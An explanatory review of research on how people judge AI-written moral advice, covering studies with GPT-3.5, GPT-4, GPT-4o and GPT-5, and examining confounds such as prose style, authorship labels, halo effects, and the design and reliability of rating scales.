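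Some evidence suggests that ordinary raters pay attention to what the advice says. Meincke and colleagues asked one group, before it had seen any advice, whether it would rather hear from a human expert or an AI. Another group chose after seeing both pieces of advice, labeled by source. The second group was more willing to choose the AI for most dilemmas, but less willing for four, including one about whether people can reserve a spot on a beach by leaving their things there and one about paying admission to a historical site owned by the Sons of Confederate Veterans. The researchers noticed after the fact that in these four cases Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract. Although post hoc, this observation is what we would expect if people wanted an answer and noticed when they did not get one.

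All these raters were also judging other people's problems. Terwiesch and Meincke would have liked to ask the readers who had written in, but the *Times* publishes their letters anonymously. Strangers can say whether advice sounds useful, but they don't find out how it worked out for the person who asked.

### Newer models

Much stronger models have replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though some research from 2026 still relies on them. Meincke and colleagues used GPT-4 throughout, and *A moral Turing test*, which found no overall preference for human answers, tested models from the GPT-3.5 family. The scores above show how people, mostly Americans, rated AI moral answers from 2023 and 2024. Most studies of newer models also changed the task, so it is hard to say how the scores have moved.

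Better models don't necessarily get better ratings. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters compared advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with highly rated Reddit comments, using 50 real posts from people who wanted help with their well-being. The raters clearly preferred both models' advice to the Reddit comments, but ranked GPT-5 no higher than the older GPT-4o. They often recognised the models' advice as AI-written and preferred it anyway, though they mistook about one in five human comments for AI. Most of the posts were not about right and wrong, so the study is only a rough guide to how people would rate GPT-5's moral answers.

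In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models dilemmas with two unattractive options and asked them to write an alternative. It could be a compromise that kept something important from each side, or a new way of framing the problem, for example by bringing in someone the original options had ignored. The human writers were graduate students or had graduate degrees. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen 3.5.

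Philosophy specialists then scored the proposals from 0 to 100 against checklists based on three ethical traditions. GPT-5 scored 93 on duties, 85 on consequences and 89 on virtues. The human writers scored 77, 74 and 73, and the other two models fell in between. The models' proposals also won more often overall in head-to-head comparisons. Length can't explain much of this, because the instructions limited every proposal to about 25 words. The humans did best against the models on feasibility. When the task was to reframe the problem, their ideas were rated about as feasible as GPT-5's and more feasible than Qwen's.

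Choi and colleagues also gave people the two original options along with a compromise and a reframing, and asked them what to do. People chose one of the two added options 60% of the time when a human had written them and 62% when GPT-5 had. This is not a strict comparison, because the human and GPT-5 proposals belonged to different dilemmas, but it suggests that a proposal can score much better on a philosopher's checklist without appealing more to someone who has to decide.

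### From one answer to a conversation

Aharoni and colleagues, Dillion and colleagues, and Terwiesch and Meincke all asked people to judge finished answers. Aharoni and colleagues chose this format because it resembles a quick search engine query and gave them more control. But many people now discuss their problems with a chatbot over several messages, and a model may behave differently when someone replies to it.

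In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before making the final decision, some participants discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no adviser.

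People rated ChatGPT far above the human advisers. Its average trustworthiness rating was 0.92 standard deviations higher. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 82% of ChatGPT's would be above the human advisers' average. The gap for rationality was slightly larger. The ratings were not blind. The researchers told everyone which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those who chatted with a human believed it. The human advisers were also ordinary participants who typed about 65 words per conversation, while ChatGPT produced 525.

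The higher ratings did not lead people to give more. Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no adviser, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues think one reason is that ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended nearly the same thing. When they suggested an amount, it averaged £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for the humans.

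But when the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. It came down to about £37 only in conversation with people who mostly wanted to keep a good part of the money. Raters who saw only the direct answer would have judged much more demanding advice than these participants received.

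## Do raters respond to the argument, the prose or the supposed author?

The raters who preferred GPT-4's answers to the students' may have thought its reasons were better, liked its prose regardless of its reasons, or both. In other experiments, raters may have marked an answer down because they suspected a machine had written it. Such suspicion can't explain much in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, where hardly any raters suspected an AI until the researchers mentioned one. But prose and supposed authorship are both potential confounds, meaning factors that affect a measurement and can be mistaken for the thing being measured.

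### What word counts can show

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a response to Aharoni and colleagues by Warren, Nichols, Petersen, Shalin and Almor, argues what its title states. *Scientific Reports* published it in November 2025, as well as a reply by Aharoni and Nahmias. If the response is right, raters who called GPT-4 more virtuous and trustworthy than the students were mostly reacting to its writing style.

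Researchers often measure style by counting features of a text. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, for example, compared persuasive messages from a model and from people using Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, software that sorts words into categories. Words of more than seven letters made up about 26% of the model's messages and 22% of the human ones. The model's messages were also longer, at 237 words on average compared with 200, and had a higher reading level, but sentence length hardly differed.

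Such counts can show that models and people write differently. It is much harder to show with them that readers respond to this difference, because the same words often affect both style and content. GPT-4's answer about the robbery mentioned the passerby's right to safety and autonomy. "Autonomy" is a long, formal word, so it raises the count of long words, but it also names a moral consideration that the student left out. A rater who preferred GPT-4's answer because of that phrase could have been responding to its formality or to the point it made.

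The ten pairs that Aharoni and colleagues used make the problem worse because GPT-4 wrote one answer in every pair. Its habits of vocabulary and reasoning therefore all appear in the same set of answers. If raters tend to prefer those answers, every one of those habits will be associated with the preference. To find out which habits matter, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same.

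Other attempts to control for style have had different results. GPT-4 had no advantage in the ratings when Terwiesch and Meincke matched its advice to Appiah's in length and layout. But GPT-5 kept a clear lead when Choi and colleagues limited every proposal to about 25 words, which still leaves room for differences in phrasing.

### Sixty dilemmas and 230 raters

*A moral Turing test*, by Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), used a much larger collection of answers and asked raters both who wrote each answer and whether they agreed with it. The 60 scenarios came from earlier research by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues. Some involved choices with no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. In the "impersonal" moral scenarios, the harm is indirect, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In the "personal" ones,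 the harm is more direct, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

Thirty people and two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003, answered every scenario with a yes or no and a written justification. The researchers ran the models 30 times on each scenario. New participants, most of them in the UK, then read about 45 answers each, roughly half of them from a model. They knew that some answers came from an AI, and earned a small bonus each time they identified the source correctly. They also said whether they agreed with the yes or no and, separately, with the justification. The researchers averaged these two replies into one agreement score.

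Raters identified the source correctly 64% of the time for davinci-002 and 71% for davinci-003, the more advanced model. With davinci-003, they did better on moral scenarios than on non-moral ones. Its tendency to repeat the question may have helped them. For example, when the question was whether it was appropriate to leave an injured man by the road to save a car's leather upholstery, the answer began by stating that this was "not appropriate" and then discussed human life, material possessions and moral responsibility at some length.

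The table shows how much agreement differed, in standard deviations, depending on who wrote the answers and on who raters thought wrote them. It combines the results for both models.

| Scenario | By actual source | By believed source |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 0.58 in favour of humans | 0.67 in favour of "human" answers |
| Impersonal moral | No clear difference (0.19) | 0.31 in favour of "human" answers |
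| Personal moral | 0.49 in favour of AI | 0.50 in favour of "human" answers |

In the personal dilemmas, raters agreed more with answers written by a model, but less with answers they believed a model had written. Garcia and colleagues call this a paradox of authorship, in which people value what the models write but deny that the models wrote it.

The paradox looks weaker when the two models are separated. With davinci-003, raters clearly preferred the AI's answers to personal dilemmas (by 0.67 standard deviations), but their beliefs about the source made no clear difference (0.11). With davinci-002, beliefs made a large difference (0.84), while the preference for the AI's answers (0.31) could have been due to chance. The good evidence for each half of the paradox therefore comes from different models and different raters.

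### A preference for the verdict

Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may prefer the AI's answers on hard dilemmas because the answers seem more carefully reasoned. A simpler explanation is that raters agreed with the models' verdicts. Half of the agreement score measures agreement with the yes-or-no verdict, and someone who rejects a verdict will usually reject its justification too. In personal dilemmas, davinci-003 endorsed the harmful act less often than the human respondents did, and most people also reject such acts.

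A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 80% of raters think it is wrong to push the man off the bridge, while humans judge pushing appropriate in 35% of their answers and the model does in 5% of its answers. If raters agree only with answers that match their own view, they will agree with 59% of the human answers and 77% of the model's. The model would have an advantage of 18 percentage points even if its justifications were no better reasoned or written than the human ones.

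The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They say it is hard to separate moral alignment from the effects of language because they did not classify the answers by the kind of moral position they took. We can therefore learn something from the raters' preference about davinci-003's verdicts on personal dilemmas, but little about the quality of its reasoning.

### Shorter answers with spelling mistakes

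To find out how much the writing mattered, the researchers had a GPT-3.5 model rewrite davinci-002's justifications to look more human. They told it to keep the same meaning, use simple language, write no more than two very short sentences and occasionally misspell a word. They also gave it three human justifications to imitate. It misspelled too many words, so the researchers corrected about a fifth of the mistakes. The edited answers matched the human ones in length and number of typos. Another 77 people then rated them alongside the human answers.

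The rewriting made the AI's answers harder to spot in all three kinds of scenario. In personal dilemmas, detection fell below 60% but stayed better than chance. Length no longer helped raters. They still took typos as a sign of a human writer, although typos were now just as common in the AI's answers. They also relied on words such as "I" and "my", which people used more than the model did and the researchers had not tried to equalise.

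Garcia and colleagues also report that humanising the answers reduced the preference for AI in personal dilemmas, and they take this as a sign that linguistic quality affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. The evidence for this is thin. Raters showed no clear preference for either source, whether they saw the original davinci-002 answers or the humanised ones. The statistical test that found a difference compared three sets of answers, including one from davinci-003, the only model whose answers raters clearly preferred. Nobody humanised davinci-003's answers, so the difference may be between the two models rather than between two ways of writing.

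The rewriting also changed more than style, because the instructions set a limit of 120 characters. Asked whether a parent may kill the eldest son to save the rest of the family, davinci-002 replied that killing is never an appropriate solution, that human life is inherently valuable and that nobody should have to make such a choice. A 120-character rewrite could keep perhaps two of these points. If raters had liked that version less than the original, the missing reason would have been as plausible an explanation as the plainer prose.

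Raters still agreed less with humanised answers when they thought an AI had written them. In personal dilemmas, the gap was 0.40 standard deviations, about half the gap for the original davinci-002 answers, but the researchers could not rule out that the reduction was due to chance.

### Surface cues and agreement

According to the abstract of *A moral Turing test*, linguistic cues including length, typos and first-person pronouns "influenced both detection and agreement." The results support this for detection. When the researchers tested the three cues' effects on agreement in each set of answers, they found only one significant effect, for first-person wording in the humanised answers. In the discussion, they write that these features had no detectable impact on agreement.

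The abstract has better evidence for its other cue, the vocabulary of costs and benefits. The researchers trained a classifier to predict raters' replies from the words in a justification, then used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. "Lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement, and "murder" predicted agreement. But these words are closely tied to verdicts, since people write about saving lives when defending the sacrifice of one person for five and about murder when condemning it. Raters who never noticed the vocabulary and judged only whether the sacrifice was right would have produced much the same pattern.

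This is modest evidence against the idea that surface style drives moral ratings. Raters noticed length and typos and used them to guess who had written an answer, but seem to have given them little weight in deciding whether they agreed. This doesn't refute Warren and colleagues, because agreeing with an answer is different from rating its writer as virtuous or intelligent, and style could easily affect those ratings more. Tone and fluency are also harder to count than typos.

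### Did belief cause the disagreement?

Raters agreed less with answers they believed an AI wrote, which Garcia and colleagues interpret as a bias against AI. They suggest that people favour their own group, and that an AI counts as an outsider partly because people do not see it as a moral agent. They draw on Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who reported in 2018 that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. On this account, raters agree less with an answer because they think an AI wrote it.

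Raters could also have disagreed with an answer first and then guessed that an AI wrote it, because the researchers recorded what raters believed about authorship but did not control it. A rater who expects machines to be bad at moral judgment has a reason to guess "AI" whenever an answer seems wrong. The bonus for correct guesses also encouraged raters to use any clue, including their own disagreement.

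Raters can agree less often with answers they attribute to AI even when their beliefs about the source have no effect on their agreement. Suppose a rater reads 40 answers without thinking about who wrote them, and agrees with 24 and disagrees with 16. The rater then guesses the sources, attributing to AI 8 of the answers they agreed with and 12 of those they disagreed with. The rater has therefore agreed with 8 of the 20 answers attributed to AI (40%) and 16 of the 20 attributed to humans (80%), which could be mistaken for a severe bias against AI.

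Something in the text could also have led raters both to disagree with an answer and to attribute it to AI. Raters took cost-benefit vocabulary as a sign of AI, and they were more likely to disagree with answers that used it. For example, a rater might have found an answer about the number of lives saved both wrong and mechanical, without either judgment causing the other.

Correct guesses can also create the appearance of a bias against AI or hide a real one. In the non-moral scenarios, raters agreed more with answers that humans had actually written. Because raters identified these answers better than chance, the answers they called human included more real human answers and would have received higher agreement even without bias. In the personal dilemmas with davinci-003, raters agreed more with the AI's actual answers, so correct guesses could hide a bias against AI. For example, if raters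 are right 70% of the time, 70% of the answers they call AI come from the AI, compared with 30% of those they call human. A 10-point advantage for the AI's actual answers would then give the supposed AI answers a 4-point advantage, enough to cancel a small bias against them. Only the davinci-002 result in personal dilemmas is hard to explain this way, because raters agreed slightly more with the AI's actual answers but less with those they attributed to an AI. Even there, raters may have guessed "AI" because they disagreed with the answer.

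### Labels assigned at random

Researchers can separate these explanations by giving all participants the same text and telling a randomly chosen half that a human wrote it and the other half that an AI did. Neither the vocabulary nor a rater's opinion of the text can affect which label the rater sees, so if the groups respond differently, the label is responsible.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran such an experiment with 189 people in the UK and six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice about each dilemma, which always favoured the selfish option for some participants and the altruistic option for others. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from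 Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. After each piece of advice, participants marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do.

The label affected what people thought of the adviser. They rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 compared with 51.1 out of 100) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy. The label didn't change how good they thought the advice was, and it didn't clearly affect their own answers. Those answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice under one label, and about 15 points under the other.

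Labels may still affect persuasion. That two-point difference is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction, so the label's true effect could be nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself. The findings on trust and reliability are firmer and agree with earlier work by Myers and Everett, who found that people trust human moral advisers more than AI ones even when the advice is identical.

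In the same experiment, GPT-4o wrote both altruistic and selfish advice, at the same length and from similar instructions. People rated the quality of the altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 on average, and the selfish advice at 39. The difference in rated reliability between the two kinds of advice was almost six times the difference between the two author labels. Fluent prose did not earn high ratings for advice that people thought was wrong. These ratings cannot show whether people evaluated the reasons or just the recommendation, because the altruistic advice came with altruistic reasons.

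Labels seem to matter more when people have to choose between a human and an AI. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, participants picked GPT-4's advice less often with labels than without them. This may be partly because a human label attracts people, rather than because an AI label repels them. Garcia and colleagues cite research on advertisements and similar persuasive content in which disclosing the source narrowed the gap in assessed quality between human and AI work but did not change how people rated the AI's work.

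This is compatible with Bigman and Gray's finding, because whether a machine should be allowed to make moral decisions is partly a question of authority and accountability. A person can firmly oppose letting a machine decide who gets a transplant and still think its paragraph about the laptop is right.

### Following advice without following the argument

If the supposed author matters so little to persuasion, we might infer that the argument persuades people. Landes and colleagues tested this by distinguishing two ways of changing one's mind, which can occur together. People defer when they accept a claim because the adviser made it, as most of us do when a physicist describes an exotic state of matter. They respond to reasons when they consider the adviser's argument for the claim and judge for themselves that it is convincing.

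One sign of deference would be following an adviser with a good record more than one with a bad record. In a second study, 490 people chatted with a program called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave half of them sensible advice and the rest ridiculous advice, such as telling a participant with lazy teammates to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance and buy at least three varieties of potted plant. Both groups then saw the same advice on a dilemma they had already answered once, about either the laptop or a used car.

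People who had seen AdviceAI give bad advice thought much less of it, but its final piece of advice influenced them about as much as it did people who had seen good advice. Before that final advice, they rated its quality at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 in the other group. Selfish advice moved both groups about 18 points towards the selfish option. Altruistic advice moved people the other way by about 6 points after good conversations and 11 after bad ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, a good record could have increased AdviceAI's influence only slightly. One sensible answer was also enough to raise the quality rating to about zero among people who had seen the ridiculous advice.

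In the third study, 663 people chatted with the sensible version, which then recommended the selfish option. Some read the original advice with its reasons. Others read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma so that it was as long as the original. A third group got absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if they are sold for only $200.

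The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Adding good reasons moved them about 10 points, which was not significantly more. Absurd reasons moved them 7 points in the opposite direction, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and follow it if they find none. Krügel and colleagues independently reached a similar result in 2026. They used a single dilemma about sacrificing someone, and adding a short justification to a recommendation did not make it more persuasive.

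This argument is weaker because even the bare recommendation included a reason. It told people to sell the laptop "for more money" and reminded them of the two prices. The extra $100 is the main reason for selling online, and everyone could see it without help. GPT-4o's reasons, such as spending the money on future upgrades, added little that participants would not have thought of themselves. A consideration they had missed, for example that the uncle had already found a cheaper laptop, might have moved them much more than a recommendation alone. So the study shows that ordinary supporting reasons add little when the case for an option is obvious, but it is weaker evidence that people ignore reasons in general.

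The reasons did affect what people thought of AdviceAI. Participants who read good reasons rated its trustworthiness and quality highest, those who read none rated them lower, and those who read absurd reasons rated them lowest. A reader rating a moral answer can notice that its argument is better and score it higher, yet be no more inclined to do what it recommends. Measuring how much advice changes people's minds is therefore a poor substitute for asking how good its argument is, and vice versa.

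### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment could separate the effects of the argument, the prose and the supposed author by varying each independently. For each dilemma, the researchers would write a strong and a weak argument for the same verdict, so that raters could not score one higher just because they preferred its conclusion. They would write each argument in both polished and plain prose, and attach a human or an AI label at random. Each rater would see only one of the eight possible versions for each dilemma, and would score how well it was reasoned.

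The results might look like this, with invented average ratings out of 100.

| Argument | Prose | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Polished | 80 | 74 |
| Strong | Plain | 72 | 66 |
| Weak | Polished | 62 | 56 |
| Weak | Plain | 54 | 48 |

Strong arguments average 73 and weak ones 55, a difference of 18 points. By the same method, polish adds 8 points and a human label adds 6. If a study only compared a strong, polished answer with a weak, plain one under the same label, the gap would be 26 points, and researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from the argument and how much from the polish. Comparing a model's paragraph with a student's has the same problem, and nobody knows beforehand which argument is stronger.

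The effect of polished prose may depend on the supposed author. It might raise ratings for an answer attributed to a philosopher but lower them for one labelled as AI, where it could seem slick. This would be visible in the separate cells of the table but not in the averages. A third label condition, in which raters learn nothing about the author, would show whether a human label raises scores or an AI label lowers them.

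Existing experiments have varied some of these factors. Landes and colleagues assigned labels in one study and reasons in another, while Garcia and colleagues changed the writing. An experiment described in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* varied how a chatbot talked before it gave a pre-written answer to a dilemma. In one condition it was formal, task-focused and logical. The answer either accepted harm for a greater good or refused to cause it. Using pre-written answers controls their wording, but the chatbot's style varied only in the earlier conversation, so the experiment tests the impression the chatbot has already made more than the prose of its moral judgment.

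The hardest part of the full design would be changing the prose without changing the argument. A language model could do the rewriting, but it can remove more than style. Nature Asia (2026) describes research in which computer models were, on average, six percentage points less accurate at identifying writers' personal characteristics after language models had rewritten their texts. For instance, the rewriting weakened the link between words about friends and the writer's loyalty. In a moral answer, a detail about a friend might be stylistic, or it might be the writer's reason for keeping a promise. Before the experiment, people who did not know its purpose would have to list the reasons in each version, and the researchers would discard any pair whose lists differed.

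The researchers would also have to ask raters afterwards whether they believed the labels. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, many of the people who chatted with a human did not believe they had. If a third of raters ignore a label, its measured effect will be about a third smaller than its effect on those who believe it. Dropping the doubters from the analysis would bring back the original problem, because people may doubt that a human wrote an answer when they dislike it. It would be better to keep all the raters in the analysis and report how many believed the label.

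## How do impressions of virtue, intelligence and emotion affect ratings of moral competence?

Aharoni and colleagues asked raters "Which responder is more morally virtuous?", a question about a person, but gave them only two paragraphs to judge from. Both paragraphs about the robbery in the alley condemned it, and neither described how its writer treats other people. A rater who chose GPT-4 had to infer good character from a few sentences of reasoning. "Which response do you agree with more?" is easier because a rater can answer it by comparing the responses themselves. None of the ten questions was directly about whether the reasons supported the verdict, although the one about rationality came close.

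When a rater ascribes a trait to a responder, psychologists call this an attribution. Raters can often sensibly make attributions from what someone writes, but one attribution tends to affect another. In the halo effect, a good general impression raises ratings on separate traits. A rater who enjoys GPT-4's confident prose might call its writer fair and trustworthy, although people can write confidently without being either.

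People will rate how moral a human or robot is with almost no evidence. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, participants looked at a picture of a human or a robot and rated how moral it was from 1 to 7, before judging any of its decisions. They rated the human highest and a robot lowest. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, cite research in which people judged a moral decision less favourably when a creepy or unlikeable robot made it than when a more likeable robot made the same one. This is better evidence of a halo effect than the picture ratings are, because the decision stayed the same. A chatbot usually has no face, but its tone could have a similar effect.

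### Agency, experience and the questionnaires

Psychologists call the way people ascribe mental capacities to other beings "mind perception". In an influential 2007 study, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people compare pairs of characters on 18 capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. The capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers called experience and agency. The HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires from research on human–robot interaction, lists 11 capacities under experience, including hunger, fear, pleasure and embarrassment, and seven under agency, including self-control, memory, planning and morality. People in this research ascribed moderate agency and little experience to robots, according to *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*.

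Morality is not always grouped with mental abilities such as memory and planning. If it belongs with them, people could consider a chatbot moral without thinking that it feels anything. But in one of two experiments in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, ratings of a robot initially split into three groups, and morality was grouped with understanding emotions. A 2019 scale by the psychologist Bertram Malle treats moral cognition, including "telling right from wrong", as a separate dimension from positive and negative feelings (HRI Scale Database, *Dimensions of Mind Perception (MMP35)*, 2025). A low morality score for an AI might therefore reflect doubts about its thinking on one questionnaire and doubts about its feelings on another.

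Researchers who study moral attributions to machines often use Jaime Banks's 2019 perceived moral agency scale. It has ten items on two dimensions, morality and dependency, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024). The morality items cover both reasoned and intuitive morality. The dependency items cover how much the machine relies on its programming or on human control, so people who agree with them see less agency in it. Banks defined the scale as measuring what people attribute to a machine, "independent of whether it actually has agency or morality".

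Other researchers measure moral agency through blame. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) had participants rate, from 0 to 100, how morally wrong it would be for an entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a bad outcome. Someone could admire a chatbot's moral advice and still give it a zero on both ratings.

Even scales with the same purpose overlap only partly. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants' scores for a chatbot assistant on one measure of positive moral agency correlated at .65 with their scores on Banks's scale, so the two measures share about 42% of their variation (.65 squared). A finding about "perceived moral agency" on one scale may therefore not hold on another.

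Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published the Godspeed questionnaire in 2009 to measure broader impressions of service robots. People place the robot on a five-point scale between two opposite words.

| Impression | Some of the word pairs |
|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious |
| Animacy | dead/alive, mechanical/organic, apathetic/responsive |
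| Likeability | unfriendly/friendly, unkind/kind, awful/nice |
| Perceived intelligence | ignorant/knowledgeable, irresponsible/responsible, foolish/sensible |
| Perceived safety | anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm |

Godspeed has no separate score for morality, but it counts kindness toward likeability and responsibility toward intelligence. If people who rate a machine as intelligent on these items also rate it as moral, the wording may have created part of the link. The pair "artificial/lifelike" also appears under both anthropomorphism and animacy, so those two scores overlap by design. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives the questionnaire 23% for quality, compared with 85% for Banks's scale, partly because Godspeed's developers did not report a test of whether the items form these five groups.

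### What a reliability of .824 means

Aharoni and colleagues planned to average their ten ratings into one overall score only if the ratings were consistent enough, with a Cronbach's alpha above .80. Alpha measures how closely ratings rise and fall together from one rater to the next. They found an alpha of .824.

If all the ratings have the same spread, alpha depends only on the number of ratings, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

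α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Solving for *r* with ten ratings gives .824 / (10 − 9 × .824), or about .32, which is a moderate correlation. A rater who favoured GPT-4 on virtue was somewhat more likely than others to favour it on intelligence, but there were many exceptions. Alpha is high mainly because there were ten ratings. With the same average correlation, alpha would be about .48 for two ratings and .90 for twenty. By comparison, the two questions about moral agency in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* had an alpha of .82, which requires a correlation of about .69 between them.

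An average correlation of .32 is also consistent with very different patterns. For example, the average would be .32 if the ratings for emotion, bias and compassion were uncorrelated with anything and the other seven correlated with each other at about .68. Alpha therefore doesn't show that the ten ratings measure a single thing, or what that thing would be.

Every rater read the same ten pairs, so these correlations reflect differences between raters, not between good and bad answers. One rater might notice that GPT-4's answers raise more relevant considerations than the students' do, and reasonably conclude that their writer is more rational, more intelligent and probably fairer. Another might hardly follow the reasons but like the prose, and so also favour GPT-4 on nearly every question. Others might care about neither and have scores close to zero throughout. In any large mixture of such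 raters, the ten scores will correlate, whether most of those who favour GPT-4 do so for its reasons or for its prose.

We cannot tell Nadia and Tom apart mathematically either. In the simplest model of the data, one hidden factor has a correlation of .565 with each of the ten scores, so any two scores have a correlation of .565 × .565, or about .32. The factor could be how well raters notice good reasoning, which would mean the ratings share a real quality, or it could be a halo. It could even be carelessness, if some raters kept choosing the same side of the page. Liew and colleagues removed 47 people from their own survey for repeatedly giving the same response.

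Ratings of mind can be much more uniform than this. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* used 17 items about pain, experience, agency and consciousness, and reported an alpha of .97, which implies an average correlation between items of about .66. Some of this uniformity may arise because participants rated a human as well as robots, and people rate a human higher on all these capacities. *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* found only mixed support for the idea that people's first judgments of a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness rise and fall together.

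Researchers can remove an individual rater's halo effect by having one group rate many answers for virtue and a different group rate the same answers for intelligence. One rater's liking for an answer then can't raise both of its scores. If the answers rated more virtuous are still rated more intelligent, something in the answers must be responsible. It could be good reasoning or polish that appeals to both groups.

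### Holding intelligence fixed

If seeming intelligent makes a writer seem more virtuous, researchers might try to remove this halo effect statistically. In an invented example, raters score many human and AI answers separately for virtue and intelligence. AI authorship correlates .30 with virtue and .50 with intelligence, and virtue correlates .60 with intelligence. The AI's answers seem more virtuous than the human ones, but they also seem more intelligent, which may be part of the reason.

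A partial correlation estimates how strongly AI authorship goes with virtue among answers that raters find equally intelligent:

(.30 − .50 × .60) / √((1 − .50²)(1 − .60²)) = 0 / .69 = 0

The AI's advantage in virtue disappears when intelligence ratings are held constant. Its higher intelligence ratings predict a correlation of .50 × .60 = .30 between authorship and virtue, which equals the observed correlation. A sceptic could conclude that raters called the AI virtuous only because it seemed intelligent.

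That conclusion may be wrong, because good moral reasoning depends partly on intelligence. Suppose the AI's answers seemed more intelligent because the AI more often identified who would be hurt by a lie, which is part of moral reasoning. Comparing them only with human answers that seemed equally intelligent would hide this real advantage, because those answers would include the same insight just as often.

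If the AI's answers seemed intelligent only because they contained long words, the correction would be right. The three correlations could be the same in both cases, so researchers would also need to know what made the answers seem intelligent.

Imprecise ratings cause the opposite problem. If random noise in the intelligence ratings lowered their correlations with authorship and virtue to .40 and .48, the partial correlation would be about .13 instead of zero. The noise alone would make the AI appear to have a small advantage in virtue that its rated intelligence didn't explain.

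### Emotion as a defect

Aharoni and colleagues reverse-scored the question about emotion, so rating the student as more emotional than GPT-4 counted in GPT-4's favour, as did rating the student as more biased. Hardly anyone would object to treating bias as a defect in a moral judgment, but treating emotion as one is more contentious. The choice made little difference to the overall result. The mean of the ten average scores was −1.29, where negative numbers favour GPT-4, and it would have been −1.22 if emotion had counted as a merit.

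The "emotional" score is hard to interpret because the word could describe a writer who feels for the man in the alley or one who has lost their temper. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reviews how different emotions affect people's moral lives. Sympathy is a response to someone's suffering that comes with a desire to help. Guilt motivates people to take responsibility and repair the harm they did. Anger can move people to correct an injustice, but stronger anger is associated with less moral reasoning and can make people more self-centred. Dong and colleagues also cite research in which most violent offenders lacked shame and guilt.

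In humans, some emotions are signs of good character, and their absence can be a warning. This is some reason not to subtract points for emotion in general. But most of this research is about what people feel and do, not what readers can infer from a paragraph. People can write movingly about a victim's fear without feeling anything, or write dryly despite feeling sympathy. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone needs feelings to understand right and wrong.

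Blind raters saw no reliable difference in emotion between GPT-4 and the students. They later tried to pick out the computer's answers and explained each choice. In these explanations, 68.2% of raters described the computer's answers as more rational or less emotional at least once.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each rater explained ten choices. A rater with only an 11% chance of making such a remark each time would make it at least once about 69% of the time. The comments were also about answers that raters believed came from the computer, and the raters were wrong in nearly three cases out of ten. Some may have been repeating what they expected of computers. The part about rationality has better support, since raters had already found GPT-4 more rational before they knew that a computer was involved. The part about emotion mostly appeared after they knew.

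Aharoni and colleagues extend their comparison of GPT-4 to psychopaths, who according to an old saying "know the words but not the music". They note that GPT-4 did well on rationality and intelligence but not on emotion or compassion. The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because the scores are relative to the students'. GPT-4's compassion score of almost exactly zero means that raters found it about as compassionate as the students, and that score is no reason to think the students resembled psychopaths.

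Making a chatbot sound warmer doesn't reliably make it seem more caring either. In the experiment that PsyPost describes, Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people in China chat with a chatbot about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was either formal or supportive with emojis. It then gave a pre-written answer to a moral dilemma, either for or against accepting harm for the greater good. The dilemma had either lives at stake or milder consequences. Participants then rated the chatbot's moral agency, meaning whether it could make deliberate choices and be accountable for them, and its moral emotion, meaning whether it could feel or express concern for others.

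Style on its own made little difference to either rating. When the stakes were low, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. When lives were at stake, they attributed more agency and more emotion to the formal one, especially if it recommended accepting harm to one person to save more people. They also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted this trade-off than when it refused. Zhang suggests that they interpreted accepting it as concern for the people it would save.

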